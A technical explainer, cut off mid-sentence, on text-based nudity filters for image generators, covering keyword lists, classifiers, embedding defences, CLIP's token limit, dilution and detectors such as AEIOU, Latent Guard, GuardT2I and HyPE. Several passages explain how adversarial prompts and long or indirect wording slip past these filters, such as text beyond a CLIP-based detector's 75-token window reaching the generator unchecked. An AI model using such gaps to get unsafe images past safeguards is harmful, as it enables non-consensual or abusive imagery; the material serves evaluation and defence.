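# Text-based nudity filters for image generators under long and indirect prompts

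## What text-based nudity filters are and where they act

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many companies that offer such generators to the public forbid or restrict nudity, and one common way to enforce the rule is a text-based defence. This is any safeguard that acts on the prompt, or on the numbers into which the generator converts it, rather than on the finished picture or the generator's weights (the numerical settings a network acquires in training). Filtering is difficult when a prompt contains a paragraph of setting and story in which only one phrase bears on nudity, or when it brings nudity about through a combination of words that are not explicit individually. Researchers have only partly established how well text-based defences work in those two situations.

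### From the prompt to the picture

A request for a product photograph of a nude lipstick on a marble table is harmless. "Nude" here means a beige close to some skin tone, but every nudity filter has to account for the word, so the prompt shows what each safeguard in the process does.

The service can screen the prompt before doing anything else with it. The simplest filter compares the prompt's words with a list of forbidden ones and refuses the prompt if it finds a match, so a list containing "nude" would block a request for nude lipstick. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the safety of image generators, distinguishes such keyword lists from classifiers, which are networks that learn from labelled examples to tell risky prompts from harmless ones. Both are prompt detectors, which label prompts safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones, but a classifier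 takes in the whole sentence and can in principle learn that "nude" is also a lipstick colour. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to build a detector without training it on prompts. The method starts with a language model originally trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. The prompt serves as the first statement and an unsafe topic as the second, and the detector flags the prompt when the model's probability that the topic follows passes a threshold.

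A service can use prompt rewriting instead of refusing a request. It replaces or removes words so that the prompt no longer asks for nudity, then generates the image. A cautious rewriter might delete "nude" from the lipstick prompt, and the customer would then get lipstick in an arbitrary colour and may never learn why.

The text encoder comes next. This network turns the prompt into the vectors that steer the image model. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Stable Diffusion. The encoder takes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, adds a marker at each end, pads the sequence to a fixed length and computes a vector for each position. Each of these vectors is called an embedding, as is a single vector that represents the whole prompt. The encoder mixes information between positions, so the vector at "lipstick" also carries some information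 from the "nude" before it.

Embedding-level defences act at this point. They change the vectors rather than the words, for instance by moving the vectors away from the direction that corresponds to nudity. The lipstick could be wrongly affected here too, because "nude" can mean the colour or an unclothed body, and the vectors for the two meanings may lie close together.

Some prompt detectors also work after the encoder. Qi and colleagues cite GuardT2I, which uses a large language model to translate the embedding back into ordinary language, revealing intent that the original wording hid. Detectors work at this stage because of adversarial prompts, which are deliberately written to pass a defence and still produce an unsafe image. Some adversarial prompts look like harmless or meaningless text, but their embeddings lie near those of explicit requests, so a detector that checks only the words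 has little evidence of what they request.

SafeGuider combines a detector with something close to rewriting. A small three-layer network classifies the prompt using the vector at its end marker. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, a search procedure alters the tokens until the resulting embedding counts as safe and still resembles the original request. Both steps rely on the embedding. "Detector" and "rewriting" describe what a component does, and one product can contain several such components.

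The image model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\bigr)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt's embedding, $\epsilon$ is the model's noise estimate, and $\eta$, typically 7.5, sets how strongly the text counts. In this set-up the words affect the picture only through $c$, so an embedding-level defence that alters $c$ influences every step. But if a trace of nudity survives in $c$, the factor of 7.5 magnifies it along with everything else. When the noise is gone, a decoder converts the result into an ordinary image.

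The image checker acts last. It examines the finished picture, so it is not a text-based defence. According to El Khader and colleagues, the checker that ships with the open Stable Diffusion software turns the picture into a vector with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. It then measures how similar that vector is to 17 stored ones, each of which stands for a sensitive concept. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black rectangle. The developers never documented the 17 concepts, but researchers who reverse-engineered them found that all 17 relate to nudity, so the checker does not block violence. It would not block our lipstick example either, because the picture shows a lipstick whatever word the prompt used. However, the checker acts only after the service has spent the computing time to generate the image.

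Concept erasure, the main alternative to text-based defence, leaves the prompt unaltered and changes the image model's weights so that it no longer draws a given concept. Qi and colleagues call such defences internal, as opposed to external filters that run beside the model, and they also class two related methods as internal. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a term to the noise estimate that steers the picture away from unsafe content during generation, while the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 filtered the training data. Internal defences have a practical advantage over filters because a person who runs an open model at home can easily leave out a separate filter, whereas the altered weights come with the model. Their drawback is that changing the weights can also damage pictures that have nothing to do with nudity.

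Nearly all of the description above applies to open models. El Khader and colleagues found no public documentation of how the filters of Midjourney or DALL-E work, and accounts of Midjourney's keyword blocking are conjecture. So published experiments mostly concern defences that researchers can install and inspect. A commercial service may combine several of these layers in ways outsiders cannot see.

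### Why services screen text, and what is at stake

People generally assume that screening a prompt takes little computation. El Khader and colleagues give lower use of time, memory and computation as a reason for their text-based design, but they state this as an assumption from preliminary comparisons, not as a measured result. The assumption is reasonable because their smallest detector has 67 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and refusing a prompt avoids all the computation of generating an image. The saving should be larger for video, where a single prompt governs many frames and an image checker would have to examine many of them. A text filter also works with any generator that takes prompts, without access to the generator's weights.

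The other reason is that a prompt detector acts before an image exists, so there is nothing to store, leak or show by mistake. This matters most when the image itself is the harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) classes intimate material made without consent as sexual violence and abuse, particularly of women, with potentially lasting psychological harm. It also treats synthetic sexual material of children as a grave threat to their rights. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which EU law prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban does not cover nudes that show no identifiable person, non-realistic artistic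 nudes, or providers of general-purpose generators that have reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

However, a picture can be harmful without showing nudity. The chatbot Grok briefly produced sexualised pictures of real people, including a Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico. A filter for nudity alone could let such a picture through because a bikini is not nudity, yet block a harmless picture of a life-drawing class. A text filter is also poorly suited to judging consent, because the prompt does not include that information.

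Nudity filters can also block harmless prompts, because cosmetics firms, art teachers and medical illustrators all use words that the filters check for. Qi and colleagues point out that some unsafe requests come from careless wording rather than bad intent, and that a refusal or a black image serves those users poorly. Rewriting and embedding-level defences appeal largely because they try to return a usable picture.

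### Length, contextual complexity and composition

When people say that a filter fails on "complex prompts", they may mean any of several things. One is that the prompts are long, with many tokens, most of which describe setting, style or story. Length matters partly because text encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. A long prompt can still be easy to understand, such as a list of sixty kinds of fruit on a market stall.

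Contextual complexity is the degree to which the meaning of a word or phrase depends on the rest of the prompt. Even the two-word phrase "nude lipstick" has some, because "lipstick" shows that "nude" is a colour. A museum's description of a classical statue has more. It might mention a nude goddess, a missing arm, a marble plinth and a Roman copy after a Greek original, and a reader has to connect the goddess with the marble to realise that she is a statue.

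Blocking the lipstick prompt is an error in interpreting language, but blocking the statue prompt may not be, since the figure is naked and a faithful picture would show it. Whether to allow the statue is a matter of policy. Anyone labeling such prompts for a test set has to decide this, and two careful people could label the statue differently.

In a compositional prompt, parts that are each harmless combine to produce an unsafe meaning. This mechanism is not specific to nudity. A prompt for a cake, forty lit candles and a row of people in paper hats will produce a birthday party, although none of the parts would be enough alone and the word "birthday" never appears. A keyword list for birthdays would miss this prompt. A classifier might detect it if its training examples included parties described this indirectly.

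These properties can vary separately. The birthday prompt is short and compositional, the fruit stall prompt is long but neither contextual nor compositional, and a full page from a museum catalogue is long and contextual, though its one sensitive word appears openly. The properties tend to occur together, however, because a writer who adds sentences usually adds context as well, and more parts allow more combinations. This makes experiments hard to interpret. If a detector catches fewer unsafe prompts once the prompts become longer, the extra tokens may have pushed the decisive phrase out of the encoder's range, the added scenery may have made an explicit phrase count for less in the overall judgement, or the longer versions may have replaced explicit words with implied ones. Telling these explanations apart requires a test that varies one factor and holds the other two fixed.

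### The measures

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe.

Recall and the false positive rate each describe the detector's behaviour on one kind of prompt. Precision depends as well on how common unsafe prompts are, and this has large consequences when they are rare. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 prompts, that 1% of them are unsafe, and that its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. (The 1% share of unsafe prompts is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.)

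| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detector catches 95 unsafe prompts and blocks 99 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 out of 194, or 49%, so slightly more than half of the prompts it blocks are harmless. To reach about 90% precision with the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.1%.

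Research datasets contain a much larger share of unsafe prompts than this traffic does. El Khader and colleagues assembled about 250,000 prompts, roughly 40% of them unsafe. With the same recall and false positive rate, 10,000 prompts in that proportion would give 3,800 correct refusals and 60 mistaken ones, a precision of 98%. A filter can therefore have high precision on a balanced test set and still refuse many safe prompts in actual use.

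Most detectors give each prompt a score and count it as unsafe if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate. For the detector they built from the language model, El Khader and colleagues offer a threshold of 0.95 to balance precision and recall, and 0.8 for critical uses in which a missed prompt is worse than some false alarms. Recall is not enough to judge a detector without the false positive rate, since a detector that blocks everything has perfect recall. Many papers instead report an attack success rate for adversarial prompts. If "success" means only that the prompt got past the detector, this rate is one minus recall, but some researchers also require that the generator produced an unsafe image.

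None of these measures suits a defence that rewrites the prompt or shifts its embedding, because such a defence may refuse nothing. Researchers instead generate images with the defence in place and check them, usually with software. El Khader and colleagues describe one such program, NudeNet, as a convolutional neural network that detects nudity in images but no other kind of unsafe content. Researchers run it over the generated images or video frames, and the nudity rate is the share in which it finds exposed body parts.

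Errors by the image detector affect the nudity rate, which is also easy to confuse with similar measures. Zhang and colleagues use a "risk ratio", the share of prompts for which at least one of two generated images is risky. If every image had an independent 30% chance of nudity, the same defence would have a nudity rate of 30% and a risk ratio of 51%. The defence's effect on harmless prompts requires separate measures here. Two common ones are the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and rises as they become less similar.

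A nudity rate also means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same generator with no defence. Zhang and colleagues gave their explicit pornographic prompts to eight open image models with no added defence. The risk ratio was 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20.8% for PixArt-alpha, a later model. An ineffective text filter would therefore look far better in front of PixArt-alpha than in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4, because PixArt-alpha produces less nudity from these prompts even without a filter.

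## Why added context weakens the signal in a text encoder

Most safety research on image generators concerns systems whose text encoder comes from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, describes training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to predict which caption went with which image. Those captions were mostly brief, which helps explain why CLIP handles short descriptions of visible things better than long prompts or prompts whose meaning depends on grammar.

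### How CLIP reads a prompt

CLIP adds to each token's vector a vector for its position. Its developers trained only 77 position vectors, so the encoder cannot represent a 78th token. The start and end markers take two places, which leaves 75 for the prompt. *Communication breakdown* (2022) notes that the encoder ignores any tokens beyond that. The image descriptions in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) averaged 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens. At that ratio, 75 tokens are about 65 words.

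Later tokens seem to contribute less even within the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, tested this on 200 similar pictures of urban scenes with long captions. They gave CLIP more and more of each caption and recorded how often it ranked the matching image first. The score rose only slowly once the text passed 20 tokens, so they put CLIP's effective length at no more than 20. A modified encoder kept improving as it received more of the same captions, so the later text did contain useful information. They suggest that CLIP's higher positions were poorly trained because too few training captions were long enough to reach them. The test measured only how well CLIP finds images, so it does not show that an explicit word at position 50 has no effect on a generated picture.

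The encoder mixes information between positions through attention. At each layer, a position's new vector includes a sum of the vectors at other positions, using weights that the network computes. In CLIP, a position can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the vector at "nude" in "nude lipstick" would be the same if a different word followed. Only the end marker comes after the whole prompt, so only its vector can summarise all of it. This summary is the pooled embedding, and many filters use it to classify the prompt.

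The image model usually receives more than the summary vector at the end marker. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) describes how, in earlier diffusion models, the encoder's output enters the image model through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture draw selectively on the text. An explicit word can therefore influence the picture through the vector at its own position, even if it has little effect on the summary. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced full text embeddings with simplified ones and found that the meanings of individual tokens were often enough to guide the image, even for prompts involving spatial relations or numbers of objects. This gives some reason to think that the influence of individual word vectors matters in practice. If it does, a paragraph of harmless scenery could change the summary a great deal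 while leaving the image model's access to the explicit word almost intact.

### When the filter and the generator read different text

Later encoders accept longer prompts. *TextTIGER* (2025) gives limits for the encoders of several generators, including T5, a language model that many of those generators use alongside or instead of CLIP. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation lists a language model, Mistral or Qwen3, as the text encoder for the FLUX.2 generators. *i1* (2026), which describes an openly documented generator, states that the mainstream practice is to cut off the end of an overlong prompt. Researchers have also extended CLIP itself. Long-CLIP keeps the first 20 position vectors and stretches the other 57 over four times as many positions, for a total of 248. The table includes SigLIP 2, a later relative of CLIP, whose limit appears in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned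 Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026).

| Encoder or generator | Token limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 64 | *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* |
| CLIP | 77, markers included | *TextTIGER* |
| Long-CLIP | 248 | *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* |
| i1 | 256 for most of the encoders tried | *i1* |
| T5 | 512 | *TextTIGER* |
| FLUX.2 | 512 by default | Hugging Face |
| Qwen-Image | 4,096 | *TextTIGER* |

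Detailed descriptions easily exceed the smaller input limits. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* found that, in one set of long captions, nearly all were too long for CLIP and SigLIP 2, and 22% to 40% were too long even for Long-CLIP.

These differences matter when a filter and a generator use different encoders. If a detector built on CLIP screens a 300-token prompt for a generator with a 512-token limit, it checks only the first 75 tokens, and the other three-quarters of the prompt reach the generator unchecked. The same gap can arise inside one product. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the first FLUX generator each use both CLIP and T5, so a detector attached to the CLIP encoder would miss text that T5 still passes on.

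A detector can produce false alarms if it reads the full prompt but the generator's encoder stops at 75 tokens. The service may then refuse a prompt because of a word past that limit, which could not have affected the picture.

The filter and the image model can have equal input limits and still work from different information. By default, FLUX.2 builds its prompt embedding from three intermediate layers of the language model (10, 20 and 30 in the larger version), so a classifier trained on the last layer's vector would examine something the image model never receives. FLUX.2 also has an optional step, "caption upsampling", that rewrites the user's prompt to get a better picture. If the filter runs before this step, it has not checked the text the generator uses.

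All of this is inferred from documented settings. Measuring how much nudity gets through such gaps would require tests on specific filter-generator pairs. Splitting the prompt into 75-token windows and checking each one could address the length gap, but every extra window adds a chance of a false alarm, and a split may separate two phrases that are unsafe only together.

### A toy model of dilution

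A longer prompt can weaken the signal even when the filter receives every token. The following toy model shows the basic effect. It is far simpler than CLIP, and its numbers are not estimates for any real filter.

Give each of $n$ tokens a vector of length 1. One vector, $u$, points in the unsafe direction. The other $n-1$ are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. The filter averages all of them and measures the cosine between the average and $u$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated:

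$$m = \frac{1}{n}\left(u + v_2 + \dots + v_n\right), \qquad \cos(u, m) = \frac{u \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert} = \frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The cosine falls from 0.5 with 4 tokens to 0.2 with 25 because the same unsafe token makes up a smaller share of the average. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* reports a similar expectation for real descriptions, that averaging embeddings over a thousand words would be ineffective.

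The words that describe a scene, such as a beach, tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, which makes the dilution worse. In the extreme case, where all the harmless vectors are identical, the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{1+(n-1)^2}$, or 0.32 for 4 tokens and 0.04 for 25.

A filter can still catch an unsafe prompt whose cosine is small. In the toy model, every harmless prompt scores exactly zero, so a filter could treat any positive score as unsafe. Real harmless prompts score somewhat above or below zero for incidental reasons, so dilution causes errors once it shrinks the unsafe signal to the size of this scatter.

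A filter can instead score each token separately and use the maximum. Extra scenery then cannot lower the unsafe token's score, but each harmless token may trigger a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per token and the tokens are independent, the filter wrongly flags a fraction $1 - 0.999^n$ of harmless prompts with $n$ tokens.

| Tokens | Cosine with the average | Harmless prompts flagged by the maximum |
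|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 77 | 0.11 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 39% |

To keep false alarms at 1% for 500-token prompts, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate per token to about 0.002%. CLIP's attention also makes this harder because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "nude" contains no trace of the "lipstick" after it. A filter that takes the maximum over CLIP's token vectors would have to treat "nude" in "nude lipstick" the same way as "nude" at the start of an explicit request.

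In principle, attention is a better solution. The average gives every token a weight of $1/n$. If the filter instead gives the unsafe token half the weight and divides the rest equally, the cosine at 25 tokens is 0.98 rather than 0.2. Whether any part of CLIP weights tokens this way has to be tested.

### What AEIOU found inside the encoder

In *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal. They use "NSFW" ("not safe for work") to cover violent and hateful material as well as sexual material. Their detector is called AEIOU, or HiddenGuard in one version of the paper.

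Wang and colleagues plotted the pooled embeddings of more than 35,000 harmless, openly unsafe and adversarial prompts using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. The harmless and unsafe groups had different distributions but overlapped too much for the plot to separate them reliably. The paper illustrates the problem with two descriptions of a woman on a beach that differ by one explicit word. Their embeddings are similar because nearly all of the content is the same, although only one of the prompts is unsafe. Wang and colleagues describe the unsafe meaning as entangled in the final embedding, in this case with the harmless context that makes up most of the prompt.

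They then looked at individual attention heads. Each layer of the encoder contains several heads, each with its own attention weights, so they gather different information from the prompt. In some heads, the outputs for safe and unsafe prompts overlapped as badly as the pooled embeddings, while other heads separated the two clearly. Some heads responded mainly to one kind of material, such as sexual content or violence. This roughly fits the toy model, since a head that gives most of its weight to the decisive words loses little when the prompt describes more scenery.

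The plot alone is weak evidence for entanglement, because two groups that overlap in the main directions of variation may still be separable in another. SafeGuider's small classifier works from the end marker's vector, which must therefore retain some usable signal. A second experiment supports the claim better, in which Wang and colleagues ran their detector on one layer at a time. The detector tended to be more accurate on the middle layers of two CLIP encoders than on the early and final ones. In T5 it did better on the later layers, so the loss towards the end may be specific to CLIP.

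AEIOU turns the finding into a detector in a few steps. It takes the contribution of each head $h$ in each layer $l$ to the vector at the end marker:

$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ from the layer below, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that the head gives to that position, and $W^{l,h}$ is a matrix of learned weights. For each head, the method uses labelled prompts to find the direction $u^{l,h}$ that best separates the two groups. It does this with linear discriminant analysis, which pushes the groups' averages apart while keeping each group compact. A new prompt's score is its component along that direction, averaged over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

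$$\text{Score}(p) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\langle c_p^{l,h}, u^{l,h}\rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

A prompt counts as unsafe if its score is above a threshold near zero. The encoder has to do nearly all of this computation anyway, so the check adds only 0.64 milliseconds per prompt on the smaller CLIP encoder.

Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 randomly chosen prompts and tested it on the rest. With the smaller CLIP encoder, it had a recall of 98.3% and a false positive rate of 0.85%. The HiddenGuard version of the paper gives a recall of 96.6% with the same false positive rate. With T5, recall was 97.3% and the false positive rate was 1.0%. The eight detectors they compared it with, including Latent Guard and GuardT2I, had recalls ranging from 17% to 73%. AEIOU performed almost as well when the training set contained no adversarial prompts.

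They also checked that AEIOU responds to the right words by removing the tokens it identified as unsafe from 100 prompts. Before the removal, 87 of the prompts produced unsafe images, and afterward only 5 did. In a harder test, they simulated an attacker who has a copy of the encoder and knows how AEIOU works. Against Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacker succeeded on 75% of 100 target requests when the only defense was a check for sensitive tokens, and on 28% with AEIOU. Retraining with 25 of the successful prompts reduced this to 6%, and combining AEIOU with concept erasure reduced it to zero.

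However, the test was easier than it looks from the headline figures. The harmless prompts were 25,008 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned images, and Wang and colleagues had first removed every caption with a sensitive word in it. That would have excluded the nude lipstick and the classical statue, so the false positive rate of 0.85% does not cover prompts like them. Many of the unsafe prompts came from users of image generators, who write in a different style from people who caption images. A detector could score well partly by telling the two styles apart. This is more plausible because AEIOU reached 95.8% accuracy after training on only ten prompts. Unsafe meaning may be very easy to find in the attention heads, or the two collections may differ in some other obvious way. Testing on harmless prompts from the same users would help to show which explanation is right.

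Wang and colleagues also did not vary the length of the prompts. Their analysis gives a mechanism by which context could hide an unsafe phrase, and the toy model shows why the effect could grow with length, but neither is enough to estimate how often real filters fail. The failure rate depends on the filter's threshold, its training data and what people request, so recall has to be measured at different prompt lengths.

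### Word order, relations and negation

Dilution weakens the signal from an unsafe word. Compositional prompts raise a different problem because their meaning depends on how the words relate. In a museum scene, for instance, it matters whether "nude" describes the statue or the visitor beside it.

CLIP is poor at such distinctions when it matches text to images. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption over one with the relation or the attributes switched. It scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes, where guessing would score 50%. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews further tests with similar results. One is Winoground, in which two captions contain the same words in different orders, and models of CLIP's type do only slightly better than chance.

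CLIP's failures in matching text with images may not carry over to a text filter, because the filter never compares the prompt with an image. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in that comparison. On this view, the text embedding records which attribute belongs to which object, and a classifier trained on text embeddings could use that information. *Lang3DSG* (2023) provides weaker evidence against this view. It plotted the CLIP embeddings of sentences that each described a relation between two objects, and for many relations the sentences did not form a group. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide information that a trained classifier would find. Further training improved a version of CLIP in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) by 14.4% on a test of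 relations and 21.9% on a test of word order.

Negation is even harder. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) had models choose among four descriptions of an image, so guessing would score 25%. Most CLIP-type models did no better or only slightly better than guessing, and the best result was 39%. Two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did not improve on CLIP. The training captions are a likely cause, since people seldom mention what is missing from a photograph. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that those captions often fail to match their image.

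As with AEIOU, though, the encoder contains more information about negation than the usual comparison reveals. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the text encoder that process negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation. Shifting embeddings along that direction made CLIP respond better to negation without retraining.

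Newer text encoders probably represent negation better. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained the same kind of image model with different encoders and shows sample pictures in which two encoders based on language models handle negation better than CLIP and T5. These samples are only suggestive, and a better encoder does not guarantee a better picture. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on current generators in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They paired each prompt that excluded something, such as a desk without a lamp, with one that included it, and compared the resulting images. Their index is 1 if the object always appears when requested and never when excluded, and 0 if the wording makes no difference. FLUX.2 scored 0.038, Qwen-Image 0.031, Stable Diffusion 3.5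 0.020, and GPT-Image-1.5, a closed commercial model, 0.093.

The software that scored the images somewhat overstated the failure. Human annotators found clear successes in 6.2% of a sample of 600 image pairs from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, compared with 0.5% for the software. But they still saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. Agreement among the annotators was limited, and a language model had written all the prompts. Both generators in the human check use language models as text encoders, so a modern encoder has not solved the problem.

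Gautam and colleagues tested only harmless subjects, but if negation fails for nudity as it does for lamps, a filter that interprets a prompt correctly can still make the wrong decision. If a user asks for "a classical goddess, no nudity", a detector that handles negation correctly would approve the prompt, but the generator might draw her nude anyway. A keyword list would block the same prompt because it contains the word "nudity".

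## Tests of prompt detectors on labelled prompts

A labelled test is the simplest way to find out how often a prompt detector fails, because it needs no images. Researchers collect prompts that people or software have marked safe or unsafe, run the detector on them and count its mistakes. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors, including their own, HyPE, on eight sets of prompts. The detectors work in very different ways, which explains some but not all of their scores.

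### From word lists to translated embeddings

A keyword filter searches the prompt for forbidden words. If it also matches letters inside longer words, a ban on "nude" blocks a request for a denuded hillside. The filter can find a forbidden word in a prompt of any length, so adding scenery doesn't hide the word as it can in an averaged embedding. However, a longer prompt contains more words that might match by accident.

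Liu, Khakzar and colleagues tested a list of 578 banned terms in *Latent Guard*, covering violence and hatred as well as sexual content. Half of the test prompts were unsafe. The list classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained a listed term, but only 54.9% when a synonym replaced the term, little better than guessing. Most of the errors in the first test were probably false alarms, since the unsafe prompts contained a listed term by design. If the list caught every unsafe prompt, it must have blocked 39% of the harmless ones.

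A trained classifier uses a language model to score the prompt for each class. Its training examples determine what raises the score, and the three classifiers in the comparison learned from different kinds of text. *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, by michellejieli, reports that NSFW-Classifier is a small language model trained on 14,317 Reddit posts to recognise inappropriate or unprofessional text. *GuardT2I*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, describes Detoxify as detecting pornographic content, threats, insults and identity-based hatred.

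DiffGuard has three trained versions and an untrained one that tests whether a topic follows from the prompt. El Khader and colleagues took most of its harmless examples from image captions and DALL-E prompts. The unsafe ones came from web captions, parental guides to films, toxic Wikipedia comments and the titles of gore videos. DiffGuard could therefore have learned partly to distinguish types of text, such as captions and film guides, rather than harmless and unsafe content.

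Latent Guard keeps the idea of a list but compares meanings instead of letters. Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe captions for each banned concept, then a harmless version of each caption. In one such pair, "a man gets killed" becomes "a man gets kissed". They trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to place each unsafe caption close to its concept and the harmless version far away. For a new prompt $p$ and each concept $c$, the network computes

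$$h_{p,c} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_c K_p^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_p$$

Here $Q_c$ comes from the concept, $K_p$ and $V_p$ come from the vectors of the prompt's tokens, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The full network combines 16 such calculations. The softmax turns the match between concept and token into a weight, so tokens unrelated to the concept contribute little. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if the result is close enough to the vector of any concept on the list.

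This directly addresses dilution, because the network reweights the tokens for each concept. However, each concept also adds a chance of a false alarm. With 578 independent concepts, a false-alarm rate of 0.03% per concept would block 16% of harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues also limited their training captions to 20 words, so the network was not trained to pick one phrase out of a long paragraph.

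For GuardT2I, Yang and colleagues trained a language model on 10 million captions, some of them explicit, to turn the embedding from Stable Diffusion's text encoder back into a sentence. GuardT2I first searches this sentence for 25 forbidden words, then measures how similar it is to the original prompt, since a disguised prompt should produce a quite different sentence.

An openly explicit prompt should pass GuardT2I's similarity check, because it matches its translation. Only the word check, which looks for 25 words, can then catch it. Yang and colleagues tested the two checks separately using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Over four sets of adversarial prompts, the word check averaged 59.7%, the similarity check 94.6% and the combination 95.6%, so nearly all of the performance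 came from detecting disguised prompts.

The similarity check also depends on how well the language model reconstructs a harmless prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding may lose information, and they show false alarms on prompts with rare terms. A long prompt gives the model more to reconstruct, which could produce more false alarms, but their tests do not separate prompts by length.

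### HyPE's decision rule

HyPE detects anomalies by learning a region that contains most harmless prompts and flagging any prompt outside it. The region is in hyperbolic space, where a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius instead of in proportion to it. This leaves room for hierarchies, in which each general idea branches into many specific ones.

HyPE gets a prompt's position from HySAC, a relative of CLIP that places text and images in this space. Each position is a point $x = (x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n)$ on a curved surface shaped like a bowl, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path along the surface:

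$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,\mathrm{arccosh}\bigl(K(x_0y_0 - x_1y_1 - \dots - x_ny_n)\bigr)$$

$K$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the surface curves. The centre of the region, $c_0 = (1/\sqrt{K}, 0, \dots, 0)$, is the bottom of the bowl. If $e_p$ is the position of prompt $p$ and $R$ is the learned radius, the rule is

$$\mathrm{HyPE}(p) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (safe)} & \text{if } d(e_p, c_0) \le R \\ 1 \text{ (harmful)} & \text{if } d(e_p, c_0) > R \end{cases}$$

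The released software, *HyPE + HyPS*, uses the opposite labels, with 1 for harmless, so users have to reverse its output to match the paper.

Because all but one of the centre's coordinates are zero, the distance simplifies. If $r$ is the length of the vector $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, then

$$d(x, c_0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\bigl(\sqrt{K}\,r\bigr)$$

With $K = 1$, vector lengths of 1, 10 and 100 give distances from the centre of 0.9, 3.0 and 5.3. HyPE's decision depends only on this distance and ignores the vector's direction, even though a kitchen and a beach may lie in different directions.

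This can work only if the encoder already places unsafe prompts farther out, which HySAC's developers trained it to do. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes training on matched safe and unsafe examples, with each unsafe example treated as a more specific case of its safe counterpart. The encoder had already learned from many unsafe prompts, so Maljkovic and colleagues' description of HyPE as trained only on harmless prompts is true only of $R$, the single number they fitted.

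They found $R$ by minimising

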